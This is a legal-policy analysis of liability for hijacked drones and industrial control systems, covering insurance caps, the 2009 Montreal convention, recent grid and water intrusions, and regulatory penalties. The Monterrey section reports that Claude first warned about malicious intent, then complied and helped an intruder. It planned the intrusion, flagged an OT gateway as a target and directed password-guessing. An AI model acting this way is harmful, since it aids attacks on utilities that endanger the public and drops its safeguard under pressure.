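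More seriously, the Regulation leaves liability to other laws. The European Commission (2008) reported that the EU had no common rules on liability to third parties and that several member states required proof of a tort, a legal wrong such as negligence. Insurance pays only what the operator owes. If a German court decided that a spoofer had "used" the drone, the keeper's insurer might owe nothing, even though hijacking must be an insured risk. Aviation policies may also exclude hijacking unless the operator pays to restore that cover.

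National law can fill some of the gaps. Germany requires keepers to insure even where the Regulation does not apply. In 2026, a draft law in the Austrian Parliament made operators responsible for insuring every drone, but allowed an alternative to separate policies in the EU's two lower-risk categories. If a single policy covers a whole fleet under one shared limit, a mass hijack could exhaust that limit.

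### A delivery drone in a crowd

Suppose a firm owns and flies a 12-kilogram delivery drone. A spoofer, who is never found, steers it into a street market. Anna has a brain injury and losses of €1.4 million, while Ben and Carla have losses of €300,000 each. The firm was careful and the drone had no defect.

In Britain, the firm owes all three the full €2 million. If it carried only the minimum insurance, which is the same in Britain's version of the EU regulation, it would have to pay the other €1.1 million itself. Bystanders with a psychiatric injury may also have a claim, because such an injury can count as material damage under the 1982 Act, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Psychiatric injury can be claimed*.

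In Germany, the three may get nothing from the firm if spoofing counts as unauthorised use. If it does not, the firm is liable, but the *Luftverkehrsgesetz* sets two limits. Each person can receive at most €600,000 as a lump sum, or €36,000 a year as a pension, which reduces Anna's claim to €600,000 and the total to €1.2 million. For aircraft under 500 kilograms, the limit for the whole accident is 750,000 SDR, or €900,000, so each victim receives three-quarters of their claim, with Anna's counted as €600,000.

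| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | €1,400,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Britain | €1,400,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Germany, if the firm is liable | €450,000 | €225,000 | €225,000 | €900,000 |
| Germany, if the spoofer "used" the drone | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |

The German victims could claim more than these limits under ordinary law if they proved negligence, but this firm was careful. The limits may also be too low because they depend on mass. The European Commission defended linking insurance to mass by arguing that heavier aircraft can do more damage. That reasoning works well for airliners, but a 12-kilogram drone over a packed market can do more harm than a 400-kilogram glider over a field.

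### The 2009 Montreal convention

The closest existing model for a hijack-liability rule is the *2009 Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties* (Centre for International Law, 2009), which a diplomatic conference adopted on 2 May 2009, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led insurers to withdraw cover. It covers damage to people and property outside an aircraft after "unlawful interference", which means an offence under either of two older treaties on hijacking and sabotage.

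The operator is strictly liable and remains the operator even if someone else seizes the aircraft. Its liability for each event is capped according to the aircraft's weight, from 750,000 SDR for aircraft of up to 500 kilograms to 700 million SDR for those over 500,000 kilograms. An international fund, financed by charges on passengers and cargo, would pay losses above the operator's limit, up to 3 billion SDR for each event. If the money runs short, claims for death and injury come first.

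If the losses exceed both amounts, victims can claim the rest from the operator by proving that it or its employees contributed intentionally or recklessly. The convention presumes that an operator was not reckless if it had put the required aviation security system into practice.

Victims can sue only the operator, the fund and the people behind the attack. The operator can then try to recover money from others, but not from a manufacturer that complied with the mandatory design rules. This simplifies claims, but it protects a manufacturer whose approved design had a dangerous flaw. If an EU state copied this rule for drones, its law would also conflict with the Product Liability Directive, which gives victims a direct claim against the manufacturer.

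The convention is not in force. To take effect, it needs 35 member states whose airports together handled at least 750 million departing passengers in the previous year. In December 2025, the status list in *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, showed ten states, the latest of which joined in 2018. Nine of them had declared passenger figures, which added up to about 13.4 million, less than 2 per cent of the required total.

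States may have waited partly because a fund of this kind works only if large aviation countries join. The fund is supposed to reach 3 billion SDR within four years. Ignoring cargo, that would require 1 SDR from each passenger if 750 million passengers a year contributed, but about 56 SDR from each if only 13.4 million did.

Cost may be another reason. The Canadian Bar Association thought the draft would greatly improve victims' position, but warned that operators would almost certainly pay more for insurance and would have to report passengers and cargo to support the fund. Canada had no such reporting system for domestic flights.

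Even if it came into force, the convention would fit drones badly:

- It covers only international flights unless a state chooses to include domestic ones, and most deliveries are domestic.
- An aircraft is "in flight" from the closing of its external doors until one of them opens. Many drones have no doors.
- The limits depend on a certificated take-off mass, which many drones do not have.
- The original hijacking treaty dealt with hijackers on board. A 2010 amendment added seizure "by any technological means", which should cover a takeover of the control link and probably spoofing. Jamming is less certain.

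The convention also handles fleets poorly. If one event involves several aircraft with the same operator, only the limit for the heaviest applies. An operator whose 500 delivery drones fell on a city in one attack would have the same liability limit as if one drone had fallen. The international fund could pay for damage above that limit, but a country that copied the limits without the fund would leave most victims with very little.

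### Can an operator do anything about a false signal?

Operators can object that ordinary satellite signals are open to everyone and that a receiver cannot verify who sent them. A delivery firm does not run the satellites, so making it pay for damage caused by spoofing looks much like making a household pay for a flaw in a manufacturer's server.

This objection was stronger in 2012. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered an authentication service on their open signal. Each satellite uses a secret key to compute a short code, sends the code with its navigation data, and reveals the key later so that the receiver can check the code. A spoofer who invents a message cannot produce a valid code before the key is revealed. The service does not stop someone from recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them late, which can still produce a false position. It also does not prevent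 jamming, and the drone needs a receiver that supports it.

A drone can also compare the satellite position with its motion sensors, its height sensor or a camera view of the ground. Motion sensors are reliable only briefly, because a constant acceleration error of b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With an error of 0.05 metres per second squared, the estimated position is off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and 90 metres after a minute. That may be good enough to detect a sudden false jump in the satellite position and land nearby, but not to finish a delivery across town.

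If the signals disagree, the drone can land at a site the operator chose beforehand or open a parachute. These responses also help against jamming. A 12-kilogram drone coming down at 5 metres per second hits the ground with 150 joules of energy instead of thousands. A parachute adds weight and may drift into traffic, so it isn't right for every flight.

The operator also chooses the route. Suppose each flight over a market has a 1-in-10-million chance of a spoofing accident that does €2 million of harm, an expected loss of 20 cents. A detour that avoids the crowd and costs 10 cents is worth taking. Strict liability gives the operator a reason to take it, even if no receiver could have detected the attack. The comparison with a household fails because, although the operator cannot prevent every false signal, it has a lot of control over whom its drones fly over.

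### The five questions

| Question | Hobby drones | Commercial drones |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm can a hijack do? | Usually one injury, though a heavier model can kill | Several deaths in a crowd, and more if an attacker hijacks a fleet |
| Who could have prevented it? | Mainly the manufacturer; the hobbyist can install updates and avoid crowds | The manufacturer and the operator, who chooses the equipment, the route and the landing plan |
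| Who can pay? | Often nobody, unless the hobbyist has insurance | The operator's insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Can the victim prove it? | The wreckage may identify the owner, but logs may be poor | Flight records help, although a spoofed drone may record a false position as genuine |
| What does existing law leave uncovered? | In Britain, mainly an owner who cannot pay; in Germany, some hijacks by unknown attackers | The same German gap, losses above the caps, and most careful operators in negligence systems |

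The attacker will often be hard to find. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), the German government reported a marked rise in sightings of illegal drones over critical infrastructure, but could say only that foreign states might conceivably be behind them. A victim should therefore not have to prove who interfered with a drone, or whether the cause was takeover, spoofing or jamming.

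A hijack-liability rule should cover commercial drones, making the operator strictly liable and requiring insurance. Britain hardly needs a new liability rule for drones, but its minimum insurance is too low to cover injuries to a crowd. Germany could stop applying its unauthorised-use exception to remote interference, as it could for cars. Countries that hold operators liable only for negligence would have to make a larger change.

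Hobby drones don't need a new rule of their own. A British hobbyist already faces unlimited strict liability, so stricter liability would add nothing. But the hobbyist may be uninsured, so for drones heavy enough to injure someone badly, compulsory insurance would help victims more.

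## Intrusions into water plants, power grids and petrochemical sites

A hijacked industrial controller does harm through the pumps, valves and breakers attached to it, so the same model of controller may be harmless in a fountain and deadly in a refinery. Intruders have reached such controllers many times, usually stopping a service for minutes or hours. None of the cases described here is known to have killed anyone.

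### How a plant is controlled

A pumping station that keeps a water tower full is a simple example of industrial control. A sensor measures the water level. A controller reads the sensor and follows a stored program, which might start the pump when the level falls below three metres and stop it at five. Operators watch the level on a screen and can change those limits. In a larger plant, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from many controllers and sends the operators' commands back. Engineers use a separate computer, the engineering workstation, to change the stored programs.

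Plants where a fault could cause an explosion or a toxic release usually have a separate safety system with its own sensors and controllers. Its main purpose is to shut the process down if, for example, the pressure passes a fixed limit. It should work even if the main controllers fail or an intruder has reprogrammed them.

A firewall or gateway normally separates all this equipment from the office network, which handles email and billing. The separation is rarely complete, because managers want production figures and contractors want to service equipment remotely. An intruder may therefore trick an office worker with an email, then cross from the office network to the equipment. American University describes this route in an explainer on water systems, adding that equipment in service for decades may not support modern security features and that utilities may delay updates to avoid interrupting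 supply. At many small sites, an intruder can bypass the office network because the controller is connected directly to the internet.

Some plants now run their supervisory system in the cloud. University of British Columbia researchers showed in a laboratory that an attacker could disrupt such a plant without entering its network, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Researchers discover a new cyber threat to water and energy networks*. The attacker would first have to control a router that carries the plant's messages. The researchers blocked selected encrypted messages, which made clean-water pumping start about 15 minutes late and kept a simulated valve open more than nine minutes too long. This resembles jamming a drone more than hijacking it, because the attacker never commands the valve.

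### From a controller to a disaster

An intruder who reaches a controller may not know what it does, because the program may identify a valve only by a number. To cause a particular accident, the intruder has to learn what each value means, how the process responds to changes and which alarms will sound. Careless changes are more likely to stop the process than to make it explode.

The safety system is the intruder's next obstacle. A chemical reactor might, for example, run at 10 bar and burst at 30. At 15 bar the safety system cuts off the heat, and at 18 bar a spring-loaded relief valve opens. If the safety system fails once in every 1,000 emergencies and the relief valve once in every 100, both will fail in about one emergency in 100,000. This assumes that the failures are independent and happen by chance. An intruder who disables the safety system first raises the figure to 1 in 100.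 The relief valve is still as reliable as before because it has no computer to hijack.

Some harm takes much less skill. Opening a circuit breaker cuts off power whether or not the intruder understands the grid. If a water pump stops, the pressure in the pipes falls and untreated groundwater can get in, so even an unskilled intruder can force a town to boil its water.

### What intruders have done

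| Case | Way in | What they reached | Physical effect | Main suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Infected emails, then stolen remote-access passwords | Control software at three power companies | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Russian military intelligence |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Office network | A transmission substation near Kyiv | Part of Kyiv lost power for about an hour | Russian military intelligence |
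| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | Office network, then an engineering workstation | The safety system | The plant shut down; no injuries | A Russian state research institute |
| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, November 2023 | Factory password on an exposed controller | A water booster station | Staff ran the station by hand | A group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | Probably a flaw in a router | Heating controllers | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for about two days | Unconfirmed, but the intruders used Moscow internet addresses |
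| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | Weak password on an exposed control panel | A water valve | About 500 extra litres a second for four hours; no damage | Pro-Russian hackers |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Exposed network devices without a second login check | Grid-connection equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms; computers at a heat and power plant | Remote control of the farms failed, but power and heat continued | Russian state hackers |

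In 2015, Ukrainian operators watched somebody else move the cursors on their screens and open the breakers. They restored power within hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. The malware used the following year also included a component meant to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it, but that component failed. Researchers later argued, based on the code, that the attackers had hoped to cause lasting damage when the operators switched the power back on.

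The Saudi intruders came closest to a disaster. They reached the safety controllers and tried to install their own code, helped by a key switch that someone had left in the reprogramming position. The code contained a mistake, so the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. Even if the code had worked, the intruders would have needed to make the process itself dangerous, and public accounts do not establish whether they planned to.

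In Norway, the hijackers had full control of a dam's valve but hurt nobody, because the riverbed below could carry about 20,000 litres a second. The same control over a valve above a campsite could have drowned people. Legislators should therefore consider the harm a site could do to its surroundings, because the model of controller and the skill of past intruders are poor predictors of that harm.

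Intruders compromised at least 75 controllers of the make used at Aliquippa, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems, according to Hammer's newsletter article *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, which draws on American government documents. In Muleshoe, Texas, in January 2024, a Russian group guessed the password to a control screen that a contractor ran, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes.

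Oldsmar, Florida, probably should not appear on lists like this, though it often does. In February 2021 the local sheriff announced that an intruder had raised the setting for lye in the water more than a hundredfold before an operator corrected it. The FBI later said it could not confirm an intrusion, and in 2023 a former city manager said an employee had probably caused the change by mistake. Nobody was hurt. If somebody had been, a claim under a hijack-liability rule might have failed because the victim could not prove there was a hijacker.

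### The American water attacks of July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Bluefield Research's *Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the known targets ranged from Plymouth, with about 80,000 people, to Braham, with about 1,700. In Braham, a water operator discovered on a Monday morning that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working, as McLaughlin (2026) reports in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*

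The campaign extended well beyond Minnesota. In July, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems in at least 12 states, according to a count by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported in SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. They most often got in through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. A targeted system may not have lost control of anything. CSIS, a Washington think tank, could locate only 55 of the sites from public information, and Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran’s Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) places 36 of its cases in Minnesota.

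The intruders changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, according to a joint FBI and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) statement described in ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants*. This locked staff out of the equipment. Báo Mới's *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ* reports that in the more serious cases the intruders also altered the controllers' stored programs, and that the FBI confirmed losses of pressure and local flooding. In Clayton County, Georgia, a pumping station failed and the authorities told residents to boil their water. Other utilities took their systems offline and worked by hand, according to Lyngaas (2026), *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*.

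Utilities said the attacks had not compromised water quality or public health, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. This may well be true even where people had to boil water, because a boil-water notice is a precaution. Such a notice can still do a small amount of harm to many people. If it costs each of 80,000 residents $5 in fuel and bottled water, the total is $400,000, but nobody will sue for $5. A water attack may have thousands of victims but only one defendant. That problem is much easier to solve than a router attack with thousands of possible defendants for one victim, because the utility could take $5 off every bill.

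The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 31 July that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible but had not reached a definite conclusion. Three weeks later, Iran-linked groups were still only suspects, according to Jones's *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (2026).

In August, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned of a separate threat in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). Attackers were using AI to write scripts for Siemens controllers, including models that run safety systems, and disguising the scripts as monitoring tools. The agencies thought the attackers were mostly studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. The scripts exploited known flaws and default or weak login settings on controllers exposed to the internet. Some owners may not know their controllers are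 exposed, because an outside contractor has remote access to the equipment.

An earlier American advisory, from April, describes intruders elsewhere changing controller code in ways that affected alarms and safety functions. The security company Field Effect points out that the authorities have not linked these intrusions to Minnesota. Eurasia Review notes that the advisory describes disruption and financial losses but no catastrophic physical failure.

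### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The main account is *AI in the Breach* by Dragos, an American company that sells security for operational technology (OT). Another security company, Gambit Security, had recovered the intruder's files from a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. Dragos then examined more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts that AI models had written.

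The intruder had Anthropic's Claude plan the intrusion and write, test and deploy the tools, and had OpenAI's GPT models process the collected data and produce structured reports in Spanish. Claude's main script was 17,000 lines long and used publicly known techniques. Claude kept revising it as parts failed, so work that would normally take days or weeks took hours.

The intruder told Claude to explore the office network but did not ask it to look for industrial equipment. Claude found a server running a gateway between the utility's operational technology (OT) and its office computers, with a web page for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. It identified the gateway's purpose, rated it a valuable target and recommended trying to get in. A single password protected the page. Claude consulted the supplier's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds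 of automated attempts to guess the password, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*.

Every attempt failed, and the intruder turned to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the control systems or seen how they were operating.

Claude therefore picked out the industrial target, but during a search that a person had ordered. The most worrying part of the case is that this person had shown no knowledge of industrial equipment. A thief who breaks into a network to steal tax records may now learn within hours that it also connects to the pumps.

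Dragos sells monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger and to advise that firewalls and password changes are no longer enough. But it also reports, less helpfully for its sales, that the models added no new capability against industrial equipment and that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure. WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing body, largely agrees in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). Its comment relies on Dragos's report, however, so it is not a second examination of the files.

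Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied, according to Gambit's research as quoted by Schneier in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic banned the accounts. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI also banned accounts and said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with Dragos's finding that GPT models processed the victims' data, unless the models refused to help with the break-ins but still sorted files.

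The AI Security Institute's (AISI) "Cooling Tower" test produced nearly the opposite pattern. An earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the simulated office network, but a newer version completed the attack. GPT-5.5 also failed the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI cautions that its tests do not penalize models for setting off alarms, so the newer version's success does not reliably predict how a model would do against a working plant. In Monterrey, a password that Claude could not guess stopped it.

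### Cheap failures and determined states

Hammer concludes that every confirmed cyber incident at an American water plant, pipeline or power facility came through a simple weakness, such as a shared password or a remote login left enabled, though confirmed incidents include only those that somebody noticed. Hammer also mentions Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that stayed inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years.

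In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic cybersecurity requirements. Some had never changed their default passwords, and others had left former employees with access.

An owner's liability should depend on whether a basic precaution would probably have stopped the intrusion, even when a state was behind it. A group affiliated with the Iranian state got into the Aliquippa utility with a factory password, and a rule excusing owners after state attacks would have excused that utility. The test is harder to apply when an attack combines skill with an owner's carelessness. The intruders in Saudi Arabia had custom malware, but a key switch in the wrong position also helped them. Those in Poland were probably state hackers, but they also found default passwords on some of the equipment.

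Three invented precautions show how the two kinds of attack differ:

| | Waterworks: private connection and new passwords | Chemical plant: round-the-clock network monitoring | Chemical plant: extra mechanical relief valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $2,000 | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| Yearly risk of a harmful hijack | Falls from 2% to 0.2% | Falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | Stays at 1 in 10,000 |
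| Harm from a hijack | $500,000 | $100 million | Falls from $100 million to $20 million |
| Expected harm avoided each year | $9,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |
| Worth buying? | Yes | Not for this reason alone | Yes |

Negligence law is probably enough for the waterworks in principle, and strict liability would add little deterrence. The precaution is cheap and well known, so a court should have little trouble finding a utility careless for not taking it.

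Liability will not and should not make the chemical plant's owner spend $300,000 to prevent $5,000 of expected harm. Strict liability can still be useful because the owner can limit the harm after an intruder gets in by installing protections with no network connection, keeping staff who can run the plant by hand, or storing less dangerous material. A court applying negligence might also expect the relief valve, but only if the victim's expert noticed it was missing.

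Strict liability also compensates the neighbours. The owner can object that a hostile state attacked the country and merely happened to choose its plant. That objection is somewhat persuasive, especially when the loss would bankrupt the owner, and it is a good argument for using public money to pay for losses above a limit. Insurance may not cover those losses, since many policies exclude war.

Sometimes a party other than the owner left the controller exposed. A town may have hired a contractor who attached the modem and never mentioned it. The victims should still be able to claim from the utility, which can then recover from the contractor. The manufacturer can prevent some of these intrusions even more cheaply. After the Aliquippa attack, the maker of the controllers changed its software to require a new password, which protects customers who would never have read an advisory.

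### Large utilities, small utilities and private plants

| Question | Large utilities | Small utilities | Private plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm can a hijack do? | Loss of power, heat or water for hundreds of thousands of people | Flooding, unsafe water or loss of supply in one town | Anything from lost production to an explosion or toxic release |
| Who could have prevented it? | The utility in most cases, but few could stop the most skilled states | The utility, its contractor or the manufacturer, often cheaply | The owner, who can also limit the harm |
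| Who can pay? | The utility and its insurer, up to a point | Often only the customers, through their bills | Large companies and their insurers, but not every small plant |
| Can the victim prove it? | Usually, if the utility must release its records | With difficulty, because small systems may keep few logs | Often, but the owner holds the evidence |
| What does existing law leave uncovered? | Most financial losses, and injuries where the utility was careful | The same, plus claims blocked by public immunity in some American states | Neighbours' injuries where the owner was careful and the controller sound, unless national law already imposes strict liability |

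Large utilities should be strictly liable for injuries and property damage after a hijack. For purely financial losses, fixed credits on customers' bills would be more realistic. If 225,000 customers each lost $100 in a blackout, the total would be $22.5 million, and a long blackout in a rich city could cost far more than any utility could pay.

Small utilities need different treatment because the people harmed by a hijack are largely the people who fund the utility. In a town the size of Braham, a $1 million award would cost about $590 per resident. The award would still help a family whose house had flooded by spreading the loss among neighbours, but a small utility has no shareholders to put pressure on its managers. It should therefore be liable only if it omitted a basic precaution, and it should belong to an insurance pool that can pay. Inspections and grants would probably prevent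 more hijacks than the threat of a lawsuit. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports that some experts think funding is not keeping pace with the threat.

Owners of private plants should be strictly liable if a hijack could injure people outside the site, whether or not the government classifies it as critical infrastructure. A refinery and a large ammonia refrigeration plant would qualify. A biscuit factory would not need the rule if hijacked ovens could ruin only its own biscuits, because the owner already has good reason to protect them.

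## Security duties and penalties for utilities and pipelines

Many utilities and pipeline companies already have a legal duty to secure their controllers, and a regulator can fine them for neglecting it. A hijack-liability rule is worth adding only if it compensates people who receive nothing from the fines, or leads operators to take precautions that regulators don't enforce.

### North American grid standards

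The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organisation, writes security standards for the power grid in the United States and much of Canada. In the United States, these Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

The standards apply to the bulk power system, roughly the large power stations and the lines at 100 kilovolts or more. The states are responsible for the lower-voltage networks that bring electricity to homes. This is a large gap, since most of the substations that intruders disconnected in Ukraine in 2015 ran at 35 kilovolts.

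Each company has to sort its control systems by how badly their loss or misuse could affect the grid. Large control centres are high-impact, and the controls of a 1,500-megawatt power station are usually medium-impact. Among other duties, the company must check for new security patches for both at least every 35 days. It has fewer duties for low-impact systems, but in March 2026 FERC (2026) approved stronger protections for them. FERC was concerned that a coordinated attack on many low-impact sites could do much more harm than an attack on one, which is the same problem as a flaw shared by a whole fleet of cars.

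Regional organisations audit the companies, which are also expected to report their own violations. In a penalty notice, NERC (2019) described a company that found all ten of its violations while preparing for an audit and reported them itself. An upcoming audit can therefore improve security, but the regulator depends heavily on companies to find and report their own mistakes.

The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to CustomsMobile's *Civil penalties, as adjusted (Rule 1602)*, a copy of the federal rule. Actual penalties have been much smaller. In January 2019, a large utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations, as Steptoe's *As cyberattacks loom so does regulators increased scrutiny of utilities cybersecurity systems* reports. The previous record was $2.7 million. NERC classed 13 of the violations as serious, according to SecurityWeek, and the utility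 also had to improve its training and oversight.

NERC did not name the company. E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* cited unnamed sources to identify it as Duke Energy, which declined to comment. Duke has more than seven million electricity customers, so if the report is right, the penalty was about $1.40 per customer, or three and a half hours of the company's revenue. The penalty averaged less than $79,000 per violation. At today's maximum, the penalty for one day of each violation would total about $201 million.

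Since 2020, NERC has filed its CIP penalty notices confidentially, so outsiders can no longer read even a redacted version. Secrecy makes sense while a weakness is still unfixed, but it also means someone injured in a later hijack may never learn that the regulator had already caught the utility neglecting the same precaution.

### Pipelines and incident reports

In May 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline's office computers led the company to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security as well as airport checks, responded with directives that require the operators of critical pipelines to report incidents, separate control systems from office networks, restrict access, monitor for intruders and install patches. Since 2022, each company has been able to propose its own way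 of doing this, subject to TSA approval and inspection.

The directives expire after about a year unless TSA renews them. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent rule that would cover about 115 of more than 2,100 pipeline facilities and systems, along with some railways and bus companies. TSA had not adopted the rule by the end of 2025. The maximum fine for breaking a directive is about $15,000 per violation per day, roughly a hundredth of the maximum for the grid.

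The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is broader but requires much less. Covered organisations will have to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its proposed rules would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

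None of them has to report yet. CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, and then two targets of its own. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

These reports won't help victims much, because the Act stops anyone from using them as evidence in a lawsuit. The proposed rule would also require organisations to preserve information about a reported incident for two years, which may be more useful (Infosecurity Magazine, *US*, 2026). The Act protects documents that a company creates solely for the report, so a victim could probably still ask a court for the controller's ordinary logs.

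### NIS2 in the European Union

The EU's NIS2 Directive mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health. They must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and report significant incidents, giving a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

The Directive divides organisations into "essential" entities, such as large electricity companies, and "important" ones. Regulators can inspect essential entities at any time but normally investigate important ones only after signs of a breach. National law must set the maximum fine for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important entities, the figures are €7 million or 1.4 per cent, again whichever is higher.

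Managers must approve the security measures, oversee them and take training. For some essential entities, a state can temporarily ban the chief executive from managing the company if the company keeps ignoring orders. Linklaters' *Does a failure to enforce cyber security laws matter*, a law firm's commentary from April 2025, notes that some member states were also planning to make directors personally liable. Germany's version makes careless managers liable to their own company, so a family whose house was flooded by a hijacked valve could not use it to claim compensation.

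Member states had until October 2024 to write the Directive into national law, and many were late. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025.

### Britain's unfinished reform

Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 are based on the EU directive that came before NIS2. Each sector has its own regulator. A regulator that suspects a breach can order the company to correct the problem. It can also give notice that it intends to impose a fine, then decide after considering the company's response. The company can appeal to a tribunal.

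The maximum fine in the UK is currently £17 million. The UK government's *Enforcement* (2025) acknowledges that for many larger companies this can be less than the cost of complying. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would raise the maximum for serious breaches to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The government intends to define turnover narrowly, so that the fine reflects the regulated services. Gowling WLG's *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says that some continuing breaches could cost up to £100,000 a day.

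The Bill would also cover companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of demand from consumer appliances, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. That threshold is under 1 per cent of Britain's winter peak demand, and is the kind suggested earlier for chargers and other grid-connected devices.

Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026 and that the Lords were due to look at the Bill again on 7 December. The new fines will need further regulations after the Bill becomes law. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment in October to help it learn how AI-related incidents happen.

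The maximum fines are hard to compare because some grow with each day of a breach and others with turnover. The table shows the maximum fines for one breach lasting 100 days at a company with a worldwide turnover of 2 billion in the local currency, all from regulated services.

| Regime | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| North American grid standards, in the United States | $158 million |
| US pipeline directives | About $1.5 million |
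| NIS2, essential entity | At least €40 million |
| NIS2, important entity | At least €28 million |
| Britain, present law | £17 million |
| Britain, under the Bill | £80 million |

### The gap in American water

No federal law sets minimum security standards for American water systems. In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of these systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had made a new rule without the public consultation the law requires, and that small systems would struggle to pay for it. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The court never decided whether the EPA had the power to impose it.

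The main remaining federal duty comes from a 2018 law. Water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks (including cyber risks), prepare an emergency plan, and certify to the EPA every five years that they have done so. The law doesn't require them to fix the problems they find. About four in five community water systems are too small for the law to cover, including the one in Braham, Minnesota, a target of the July 2026 attacks.

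Some states require more. New Jersey, for example, makes many water companies maintain a cybersecurity programme. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2024 and 2025 to create a body like NERC for water.

Liability would therefore add the most in the American water sector, because the government requires so little security there. Unfortunately, many defendants in that sector also have the least money.

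### What liability did to a large utility

In 2018, a power line belonging to the California utility PG&E started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, for which the maximum fine was about $3.5 million. The state's utility regulator imposed penalties of about $2 billion, mostly by making shareholders pay for safety work. Both amounts were much smaller than the $13.5 billion, partly in shares, that PG&E agreed to provide to people harmed by this and several other fires.

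The compensation was so large partly because California courts hold even careful utilities liable for property damage from their equipment. PG&E went bankrupt in January 2019. That autumn it cut off power to more than two million people on dry, windy days to keep its lines from starting more fires.

This is much stronger evidence that liability can change a large utility's behaviour than the record of cybersecurity fines. But in 2023, California's supreme court rejected a claim for losses from the power cuts because allowing the claim would have interfered with the regulator's authority over the cuts. PG&E therefore had to pay for fires but not for the outages it used to avoid them, which gave it a reason to cut off power to too many people. A water company that owed compensation for harm from a hijacked valve, but not for interrupting the water supply, might similarly shut down its pumps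 at the first suspicious login.

The state also had to set up a fund of about $21 billion for future fires, financed by utility shareholders and customers. Unlimited liability for a large hijack could lead to the same result.

### Why utilities are hard to sue

An American utility sells its service under a tariff, a list of prices and conditions that a state regulator approves. Tariffs often exclude liability for outages unless the utility was grossly negligent or caused them deliberately. In 1999 the Texas supreme court enforced such a clause against a supermarket whose food had spoiled in a power cut. Regulators accept these clauses because customers would otherwise pay for everyone's outage losses through higher prices.

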